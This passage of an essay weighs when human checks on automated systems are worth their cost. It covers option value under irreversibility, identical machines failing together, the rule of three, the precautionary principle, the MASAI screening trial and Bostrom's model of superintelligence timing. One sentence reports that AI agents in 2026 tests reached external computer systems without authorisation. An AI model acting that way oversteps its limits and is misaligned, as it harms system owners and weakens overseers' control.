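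The threshold for weapons is less clear. Sparrow, Shany and Shereshevsky all leave room for autonomous weapons that did much less harm than soldiers, but Asaro would reject them at any level of performance, and Heyns would insist on human control even if many lives were at stake. Any exact figure will seem arbitrary, since it is hard to explain why saving 1,000 people would justify something that saving 999 would not. But a defender of caution who accepts some threshold can't avoid the question by declining to give a figure. If a machine reduced deaths by 99 per cent, its opponents would have to count each death it caused as more than a hundred deaths it would have prevented. None of these writers defends a weight that high, except those who reject such machines whatever the numbers.

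## Harm that cannot be undone

Someone who counts every death equally, whether a machine or a delay causes it, can still have a good reason to keep a human check for a while. A hospital that leaves a nurse in charge of an automatic pump this year can remove her next year, but if it removes her now and the pump does permanent harm, putting her back next year won't undo it. Keeping a choice open has value when people expect to know more later, and economists have worked out how to calculate that value.

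### The option value of waiting

The basic result dates from 1974, when the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. The authorities can log a preserved forest later, but they can't bring back a cleared one. In the same year Claude Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a ring road that threatened public forests around Paris. Planners usually replaced the unknown future benefits with their average and chose the option with the higher total. That method leads to irreversible choices too often, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk, because it ignores that the planner can react to what he learns.

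Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple formula for land that a planner can develop now or later. Let *B*₀ be the later benefit if the land is still undeveloped and *B*₁ the later benefit if someone has developed it. Both depend on *θ*, which stands for whatever the planner doesn't know now but will know by then. The option value of waiting is

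E[max{*B*₀(*θ*), *B*₁(*θ*)}] − max{E[*B*₀(*θ*)], E[*B*₁(*θ*)]},

where E means the average over everything *θ* might turn out to be. In the first term, the planner learns *θ* and then picks the better option. In the second, he has to pick one option using only the averages. The first term is never smaller, since a planner who knows more can always make the choice he would have made in ignorance. The two are equal if nothing he could learn would change his mind.

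Suppose a health service is deciding whether to let a system run without human checks for the next ten years. There is a 90 per cent chance that the system is sound and will save 100 lives a year. Otherwise it has a hidden fault that will lead to 5,000 deaths, which nobody can prevent once the system is running. The table shows the expected number of lives saved, averaged over the two possibilities.

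| Policy | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 | 400 |
| Keep the check for a year, learn whether the system is sound, deploy only if it is | 0.9 × 900 | 810 |
| Deploy now, when an unsound system can be withdrawn after 100 deaths | 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 100 | 890 |
| Keep the check for a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.9 × 900 − 0.1 × 5,000 | 310 |

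Waiting a year gives up 90 expected lives, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the system would have saved 100 people. The information the health service gains by waiting is worth 500 lives, the difference between 810 and 310, which is the option value in Fisher's formula. Waiting therefore saves 410 more expected lives than deploying now.

Waiting has an advantage only if the harm cannot be undone and the health service learns something from the delay. If it can withdraw an unsound system after 100 deaths, deploying now saves 80 more lives than waiting. If it learns nothing during the year, waiting loses 90 lives. Many demands for a human check meet only one of these conditions. A rule that keeps a driver in every taxi, with no plan to compare cars with and without one, loses lives each year without producing any information.

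Irreversibility doesn't rule out acting at once, either. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed it did. Arrow and Fisher treated the lost option as reducing the benefits of acting, which might still exceed the costs. In the example, deploying now is better if the chance that the system is unsound is below about 2 per cent, or if the chance stays at 10 per cent but the fault would kill fewer than 900 people. Anyone who wants to wait therefore needs at least a rough idea of how likely and how large the harm is, which is difficult to get when nobody knows the probabilities.

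Critics who see omission bias in every request for delay should allow for this kind of reasoning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested whether people choose more reversible options when they expect more information, as Henry's result implies a rational person should. Their data strongly supported this prediction. The experiment shows that reluctance to commit can be a sensible response to what people expect to learn, though it doesn't show that opponents of robotaxis reason this way.

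The simplest version of the theory covers only all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The option value can also be too small to matter much. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered far less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

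### What the waiting year can teach

In the example, the health service learns everything after one year. Real tests are slower and less reliable, but waiting may still be worthwhile. If the answer took five years, waiting would be worth 450 lives, more than the 400 from deploying now. If it took six, waiting would be worth only 360. A one-year test that never rejected a sound system and caught half of the unsound ones would make waiting worth 560. When the possible loss is this large, even a poor test can justify a short delay.

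But the test has to be possible while the check is in place. Fisher and Hanemann point out that an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the Californian coast, while biologists can learn whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without felling the forest. They agree that if people can learn only by going ahead, the case for some development is stronger, though how much stronger depends on how many wells the company needs to drill.

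Some questions about machines can be answered before the machines are put to use. A pump could calculate doses for a year while nurses continued to set them, and researchers could then compare the two sets. Other questions can be answered only through use, because nobody knows how pedestrians will behave around driverless cars until there are driverless cars. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that when regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, from *Economic Policy*, the journal that published his paper, adds that the argument is weaker if nobody can reverse the rollout. Discovering a fault does little to help people who can no longer be protected from it.

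The case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible step can provide the information, as Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* with the example of releasing genetically modified organisms. Often, however, a small step is enough. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms that can deploy AI at once, wait, or pay for a limited pilot that gives them some information while leaving the larger decision open. Suppose the health service tries its system on 1 per cent of patients for a year, and that benefits and deaths shrink in proportion. A sound system saves one person during the pilot and 900 afterwards, while an unsound one kills 50. The pilot is then worth about 806 lives, almost as many as a year of waiting that revealed everything at no risk. It would be worth much less if the fault appeared only when every hospital used the system.

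Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend this idea from one pilot to a gradual rollout. In their model a technology is either beneficial or harmful, nobody can scale it back, and people learn about it through wider use and as time passes. The company in charge may ignore some of the harm or keep an outsized share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who doesn't know what the company wants or how it learns gets the best guaranteed result from a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which changes as evidence arrives. In their account, delay also gives people time to make the technology safer or prepare for its effects. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise conclude that when society learns about risks over time, adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

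### The people who die while others wait

If the system in the example is sound, 100 people it would have saved die during the waiting year. Their deaths are as permanent as any the system might cause, so it seems arbitrary to call only the deaths it causes irreversible.

Sunstein, who argued alongside Vermeule that governments can't claim merely to let people die, has also defended special precautions against irreversible harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommended that regulators who don't know how large or likely such a harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. But in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he acknowledged that every death is irreversible and that, since time runs only forwards, so is every other loss. Precautions can also cause irreversible harm. He mentions an exception that American courts made when deciding whether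 to halt projects that threatened the environment. They would not block a logging road if foresters needed it to remove diseased trees, because blocking it might let the disease spread through the forest. When there are irreversible losses on both sides, Sunstein concludes, regulators have to compare how likely and how large they are.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats the word "irreversible" as a sufficient reason for a human check. But the calculation already includes the people who die during the waiting year, as 90 expected deaths valued the same as any others. The two losses differ in scale and in what people can still do afterwards. The health service can still deploy the system after a year of waiting and save 900 people over the next nine years, but it can't save any of the 5,000 after deploying an unsound one. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be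 left to make a later choice.

Delay can sometimes remove options. The American judge Richard Posner used the idea of option value to argue for cutting greenhouse gas emissions early, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for so long that waiting makes it harder to slow the warming later. Sunstein replies that spending on emissions cuts is also irreversible, though he thinks the danger of climate change justifies it. If a machine could contain an epidemic in the first week but not in the fifth, a month's wait for approval would remove the option of containing it. People who use option value to defend human checks have to accept that in such a case it would favour letting the machine act at once.

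Sunstein also considers who loses when the option is kept open. In the example, waiting harms this year's patients, and most of the benefit goes to later patients. Someone with a few months to live gains nothing from a decision that the health service will make next year. The health service could let dying patients choose to use the system immediately while others wait if the risk falls mainly on the patient who uses it, but not if one patient's use endangers everybody.

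People may also pay too little attention to catastrophes. Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives two reasons. People sometimes underestimate how much a very large but unlikely loss matters, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now for benefits much later. An official who fears the blame for one wrong approval may therefore be too cautious about a single drug and not cautious enough about a disaster that would happen after he retires.

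### Copies that fail together

The example assumes that one fault could kill 5,000 people. A careless nurse or a drunk driver can't do nearly so much damage, and different people's mistakes usually happen at different times and for different reasons. But machines often run the same software. If one pump misreads a certain kind of patient record, every pump with that software will misread it too, perhaps thousands of times before anyone has investigated the first death.

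Suppose 10,000 hospital wards each have a nurse who sets doses, and each nurse independently has a 1 per cent chance of killing a patient by mistake in any year. Now suppose 10,000 identical pumps replace the nurses. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault in the shared software kills one patient on every ward, and otherwise the pumps kill nobody.

| | Average deaths a year | Most years | Worst year in a century |
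|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 100 | 80 to 120 | about 125 |
| Identical pumps | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |

The pumps and the nurses are equally dangerous on average, but this would probably not show in their records. Over ten years, the nurses would cause about 1,000 deaths, while the pumps would have a 90 per cent chance of causing none. A good record can therefore be misleading if all of it comes from copies of one system. Waymo's millions of miles are strong evidence about ordinary crashes, which happen to one car at a time, but much weaker evidence about a fault that might affect the whole fleet on one day.

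If every death counts equally, spreading the deaths over more years is not in itself a reason to prefer the nurses. It is a reason if 10,000 deaths in one year would do further damage that 100 a year would not, for example by overwhelming the hospitals that treat the injured. The nurses' errors also give hospitals frequent small warnings, while hospitals may get no warning about the pumps before the catastrophe.

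Human errors aren't fully independent. Nurses learn from the same textbooks, soldiers follow the same orders, and doctors across the United States prescribed Vioxx. Adding people doesn't always stop a shared fault, either. If 10,000 nurses approve whatever dose the pump suggests, they will all approve the same dose when it is wrong. Their review protects patients against a shared fault only if at least some nurses judge the dose for themselves and can warn the others.

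A shared fault is easier to correct because engineers can repair it everywhere at once. If hospitals noticed the problem after 100 deaths and switched off every pump, 100 people would die in the bad year instead of 10,000. The long-run average would fall to one death a year, compared with 100 for the nurses. If 10,000 nurses had a bad habit, the health service would have to retrain each of them, and some would go back to the habit.

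So identical copies can be either much safer than people or much more dangerous, depending on whether someone can stop them in time. Investigators have time to act on a fault that kills one patient a day, but not on one that kills 10,000 overnight. Repairs are also risky, because a faulty update reaches every machine too. Hospitals can reduce this risk by installing each update on a few wards first, which slightly delays the full rollout but gives them a chance to spot faults before it.

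### When the people have gone

Switching off 10,000 pumps helps patients only if somebody can still set the doses by hand. After several years without nurses in this role, the hospitals may have nobody who remembers how. They may also have spent the nurses' salaries on something else and rewritten their procedures around the pumps. Switching the pumps off could then kill more patients than the fault would. A decision that was reversible in its first year can become irreversible in practice because the institutions using the machine have changed.

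A similar problem arises in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires officials to study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it. In a 1989 case that Sunstein describes, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, thought courts should often halt a project if officials had skipped this step, because a late study may change nothing. He suspected officials of a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built".

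Breyer's instinct looks very much like status quo bias, which critics blame for keeping people in charge of machines. The same bias would lead people to keep a bad machine running once they were used to it. The bias is therefore a reason for caution before deployment, though a poor reason to keep an existing check.

In the ten-year example, deploying at once was worth 890 lives if the health service would withdraw an unsound system after 100 deaths. But waiting a year becomes the better choice if there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that the service would hesitate, or have no staff left to take over, until all 5,000 had died. A company that says it can always withdraw its product should therefore explain who would decide to do so, on what evidence, and who would take over the work immediately.

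Institutions can keep the option of going back from automation without having a person approve every decision. A hospital could have its nurses set doses by hand for a few days each month, or leave the pumps out of one ward. A legislature that doubts it would revoke a permit later could make the permit lapse automatically when deaths pass a certain number. Sunstein calls the benefit of restricting one's own later choices in this way "precommitment value" and compares it to Ulysses, who had himself bound to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. All these measures have drawbacks, but far smaller ones than having a nurse approve every dose.

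Human checks can become entrenched too, because people build careers on them and officials fear the blame for removing them. Suppose the health service keeps its check for a year and the system proves sound. The service might still leave the check in place for the whole ten years, in which case the system never saves anyone. If the chance of this is more than about 51 per cent, waiting is worth less than deploying now, even though deploying now risks 5,000 deaths. Anyone who defends a check as temporary therefore has to show that it will end.

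Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, an adjustable speed limit, partly answers this problem. Among the policies that give the best guarantee in their model, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, whatever had happened in the meantime. But the regulator in the model always acts for society and raises the cap when the evidence supports it. A real regulator may need a deadline that forces a decision.

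## Harm that is poorly understood

In the examples of waiting for a year, the health service knew that there was a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault and that the fault would kill 5,000 people. Nobody has such numbers for a new machine. A hospital can look up how many patients died last year because a nurse set the wrong dose, but a new pump has no such record. Some defenders of human checks think this is reason enough for caution, because they would rather keep a system whose failures they can count than adopt one whose failures they have to guess. The strength of this reason depends on what a machine's record can reveal and whether the check helps people learn more.

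### What a clean record shows

Suppose a pump has set *n* doses without killing anyone. If each dose independently has a probability *p* of killing the patient, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 3,000 doses without a death, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, since a pump that never fails would have the same record.

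Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. The paper also covers harder tests, which allow for some failures.

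| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

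Waymo's cars have driven 50 million driverless miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their fatal crash rate is still 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate in the same places.

A car that caused 68 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would still have a 62 per cent chance of failing the 275-million-mile test by causing at least one death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The test is therefore much more likely to reject the safer car than to accept the one that is no safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock recognise that failing to detect a safer car is also a serious error, because it could "needlessly perpetuate the risks posed by human drivers".

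The old system's failure rate is also less certain than it looks. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now. Many injuries and crashes also go unreported.

### When past trials stop counting

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that future use will resemble them, but few machines run for long without a change to the system or its conditions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND calculation but points out that it assumes an unchanging system in unchanging conditions.

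Cars that have driven 275 million miles in Phoenix have driven through almost no snow, so their record is weak evidence of how they would perform in a Minneapolis winter. Similarly, running ten thousand pumps safely for a day does not provide ten thousand independent tests for a fault that appears only on 29 February, because they all use the same software.

Updates cause a similar problem. If a company drives 275 million miles but replaces the software every 25 million, the current version has driven only 25 million miles, which leaves an upper bound of 12 deaths per 100 million miles. Most updates change little, so discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict. But nobody can be sure how many to count without knowing what the update did.

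Ordinary trials are almost irrelevant when a system faces an adversary. Suppose an air-defence system correctly identifies 10,000 airliners in a row. The rule of three puts its error rate below 3 in 10,000 for aircraft like those. But an enemy who discovers a signal that makes the system mistake an airliner for a missile can send it every time, so the error rate from the trials no longer applies.

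Some failures also have little to do with the task people measure a machine on. During tests in 2026, AI agents from more than one laboratory reached external computer systems without authorisation, a kind of failure that an average score does not reveal.

### The precautionary principle

Many laws deal with uncertainty through the precautionary principle. Its weak versions let regulators act against a threat of serious or irreversible damage before anyone has proved that it will occur. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Sunstein explains that the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage and reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to introduce a product has to show that it is safe.

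*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. If a hospital lets its pumps run alone, a hidden fault may kill patients; if a nurse must approve each dose, the delay may kill them; and if the nurse does this only at night, both may happen. People who think the principle supports keeping the nurse have usually considered the risk of a pump fault but not the risk of delay.

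Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein attacks a caricature of the principle. Sachs reads the strong version as a rule about who must do the research. Under this rule, companies must investigate the dangers of their products before anyone suffers harm, but they need not eliminate all risk, and regulators may still weigh one risk against another. The rule makes practical sense because the company knows its machine best and can usually test it most cheaply. If regulators had to prove that a machine was dangerous, the company would be better off not looking for dangers.

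But companies must be able to meet the burden of proof. A regulator who demanded proof from 11 billion miles of test driving before the first sale would in effect ban self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that it may be impossible to establish the safety of these cars before the public uses them, even with simulations and other methods.

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed another repair in 2015. He requires consistency, meaning that the reasoning for a precaution must not also count against it. If the mere possibility of a few deaths is enough to forbid the unsupervised pump, it is also enough to forbid the nurse, so a consistent regulator has to give up that standard. The regulator could instead forbid only what might plausibly kill thousands of people at once. A fault in shared software might do that, but nurses who make their own mistakes on separate wards almost certainly won't,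 so this standard supports requiring the nurse without also forbidding her.

With this repair, the principle is useful when only one option could lead to a catastrophe. When the options differ by a few ordinary deaths a year, it doesn't show which is better, and the regulator has to estimate the deaths from each.

### Disliking the unknown

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, even though they have no reason to think the second offers worse odds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. A similar feeling may have made some students in the vaccine experiment hesitate once they heard that nobody could identify the susceptible children.

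Suppose nurses in a health service kill 100 patients a year by mistake. Researchers think that pumps would kill 40, 80 or 120, with each figure equally likely, so the average is 80. Keeping the nurses because their figure is certain means 20 more expected deaths a year. If every death counts equally and the service can't learn more by waiting, it would do better to switch to the pumps.

Suppose that the pumps will probably kill 40 patients a year, but that there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that would kill 10,000. The average is then about 140 deaths, so the nurses are the better choice, even though the pumps would do better 99 times out of 100. A person can refuse the pumps simply because she includes the worst case in the average, without any special dislike of the unknown. People who quote the most likely figure leave that case out.

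There are other good reasons to discount an uncertain estimate. It often comes from the company that sells the machine. And if a hospital briefly tries ten pumps and buys the one with the fewest errors, that pump's result was probably partly luck, so the hospital should expect more errors in use than in the trial.

Comparing the upper bound for a machine with the average for people is less reasonable. Suppose nurses kill one patient in 2,000 and the pump has set 3,000 doses without a death. Its upper bound of 1 in 1,000 is worse than the nurses' rate, but its true rate may well be better. After 6,000 doses without a death, its upper bound would equal the nurses' rate. Penalizing a machine for uncertainty in this way is defensible if the penalty shrinks as evidence arrives. Someone who can't say what evidence would remove the penalty probably just dislikes the machine.

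It also matters whether the uncertainty is about the average or the worst case, because each takes different evidence to reduce. Ordinary use will gradually show how often a pump gives a wrong dose, but even years of use may not reveal a rare fault that could affect every pump at once. To reduce that danger, engineers have to look for such faults deliberately, and hospitals have to limit how many pumps could fail before someone switched them off.

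### Learning without a permanent check

Before relying on a machine, an institution can often learn how it performs by running it alongside people without showing them its results. In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every examination, looking for signs of cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such test, the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which software also read the examinations but the radiologists could not see its results. Examinations that the software scored highly enough went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had picked them out.

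The researchers could then work out how different combinations would have performed on the same women. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one radiologist plus the software found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4 per cent fewer women for further tests. The researchers learned this without making any patient depend on the software alone. However, when the results are hidden from doctors, researchers cannot observe how doctors would respond to them, including whether they would rely on the software too much.

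Staged release, which starts with a few patients and adds more as long as nothing goes wrong, can answer questions that arise only in real use. Suppose a health service starts with 300 patients, and each later stage doubles the total number treated. Each new stage then has as many patients as all the earlier ones together, so if nobody has died so far, the rule of three puts the expected deaths in the next stage at no more than about 3. After twelve doublings, which take a year at one stage a month, the service has treated about 1.2 million people. This works only for failures that appear before the next stage begins, so a drug or machine that causes harm slowly needs longer stages.

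Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach called "planned adaptive regulation". From the start, the rules would provide for pilot studies to produce evidence, scheduled safety boards to review it, and changes to the safety requirements in response.

A rule that requires a human check can also expire, say after two years, but the law should settle what happens if the evidence is still missing by then. The company would gain by withholding its data if the check lapsed automatically, while officials who liked the check would gain by never looking at the data if it continued automatically. The legislature could avoid both problems by keeping the check if the company fails to deliver the data, and ending it if the company delivers the data but the regulator makes no decision. Deadlines can rush officials into bad approvals, as suggested by the drugs that the FDA approved just before its own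 deadlines. The regulator should therefore be able to extend the check once, if it names the missing evidence.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Randomised trials usually give the best evidence, and Swedish researchers have run one on a human check in breast cancer screening. The trial, MASAI, compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which software decided how many radiologists would read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of the two systems (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

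In the AI group, the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For higher scores the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. They were supposed to call back women in the top 1 per cent unless the software had obviously made a mistake. People made every decision about whether to call a woman back.

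The trial included a safety check after about 80,000 women. By then, radiologists had detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the software-supported group and 5.1 in the other group, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the software was causing radiologists to miss cancers, so Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) let the trial continue.

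| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and called back almost the same number of healthy women. But finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have hurt anyone. The researchers had therefore chosen a different main measure, the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

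Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that interval cancers were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. It narrowly passed, but they did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Part of the gap may be chance. If not, many of the additional cancers would have surfaced after more than two years or not at all. The trial has not shown whether finding them saves lives.

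Even so, the trial showed whether a hospital could safely give up the second reader for most women, the thing hospitals most needed to know. Half of the women had the new system from the first day, so not everyone had to wait for it. The trial covered one version of the software, one make of mammography machine and sixteen radiologists.

Other hospitals can't assume that they will get the same result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of software reading mammograms on its own. On average, the software gave a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without it 89 per cent of the time, but in a new screening programme the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 96 per cent. The paper concludes that each programme must test the software on its own patients, and that the evidence does not support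 replacing radiologists altogether. In a smaller set of studies, the software alone wrongly flagged about 76 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 in both groups in MASAI. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different women and used different thresholds, but it suggests that the remaining radiologist prevents many false alarms.

### Whether people improve on the machine

MASAI had no group in which the software worked alone, so it could not measure what the remaining radiologist contributed. Researchers have made that comparison for many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone by 0.23. In more than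 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how many human checks work.

Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the people were worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people with the AI's help 69 per cent, so the human check made the AI's results worse. When the same researchers asked people to classify pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the machine.

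*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, with 420 newer papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, although less than a tenth of the comparisons included the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. MASAI fits this finding to some extent, since the software sorted the examinations and the radiologists made the diagnoses. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may contain errors.

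These results support the critics' claim that a human check can remove part of a machine's benefit, but they concern average performance. Some of the experiments asked people to judge as few as 15 images, far too few to include a failure that happens once in a million cases. A supervisor who makes a machine slightly worse on ordinary days could still be worth having if she would notice a rare disaster. A hospital could test whether she would by feeding the machine faulty data in a drill and measuring how long she takes to stop it.

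### The complaint about clinical AI

While researchers collect such evidence, patients may go without software that would help them. In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), two Boston doctors, Dreyer and Hillis, complain that American rules keep medical AI from patients who could use it. One review they cite found that 97 per cent of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and only 8 per cent in the United States. Another found that the FDA had authorised just one of 26 AI devices for examining tissue samples that were on sale in Europe and Britain. A program from Harrison.ai can report 124 findings on a chest X-ray abroad but only five in the United States. The FDA had rejected Harrison.ai's petition for an easier route to approval. The doctors disclose ties to the company through board service and joint research.

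Their complaint resembles Wardell's about drug lag, and at first it has the same gap, because the figures show how many products American patients lack but not how many patients would have lived or recovered with them. Some of the missing devices may be no better than the doctors who now do the work.

Dreyer and Hillis are more persuasive about the form regulation should take. The FDA concentrates its review before a product goes on sale, which suits a pacemaker but not software that its maker keeps updating. They want AI to be reviewed before sale and monitored afterwards, pointing out that doctors are assessed repeatedly throughout their careers. This would also deal with updates, because each new version would build up its own record. For the chest X-ray program, the FDA could authorise more of the 119 missing findings as hospitals tested them, starting with those where a second look by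 a radiologist would quickly expose an error.

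## Delaying superintelligence

Dreyer and Hillis complain about delays to medical software that hospitals abroad can already buy. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the American venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) makes a similar complaint about AI that nobody has built yet. He thinks AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes and pandemics to friendly fire in war, so he believes any slowdown will cause deaths. He considers the deaths an AI would have prevented "a form of murder" if people stopped that AI from existing.

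Murder is the wrong word because a murderer intends someone to die, while people who want to slow AI down usually say they are trying to prevent deaths. The manifesto also assumes that the delayed AI would have saved more people than it killed, but it doesn't estimate either number.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the reversal test with Toby Ord, attempts the calculation that Andreessen leaves out. He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans.

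### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some opponents compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to ban superintelligence worldwide. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone now alive will die anyway, as 170,000 people do every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but the patient will die soon without it and could live for many healthy years if it succeeds.

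In his first model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

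(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If it added five, the limit would be 11 per cent.

Life expectancy is also an average, and people may reasonably care about more than the average. A launch with a 50 per cent risk gives an expected 700 years, but that figure averages an even chance of dying at once and an even chance of a very long life. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. His later models allow for this reluctance, which generally makes the best delay longer.

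### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model allows the launch to wait while researchers make the system safer. If it takes place after *t* years, the expected number of years left to a person now alive is

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) (1 − *p*₀ e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *p*₀ is the risk of universal death if the launch happened today, and *r* is how fast safety research reduces that risk. The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest when

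*t* = (1/*r*) ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

If this is zero or negative, the best time is now. The table gives the results for two starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay, starting from 10% | Best delay, starting from 50% | Risk left at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 50% |
| 5% | none | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | none | 9.4 years | 19% |
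| 20% | 5 weeks | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 1% |

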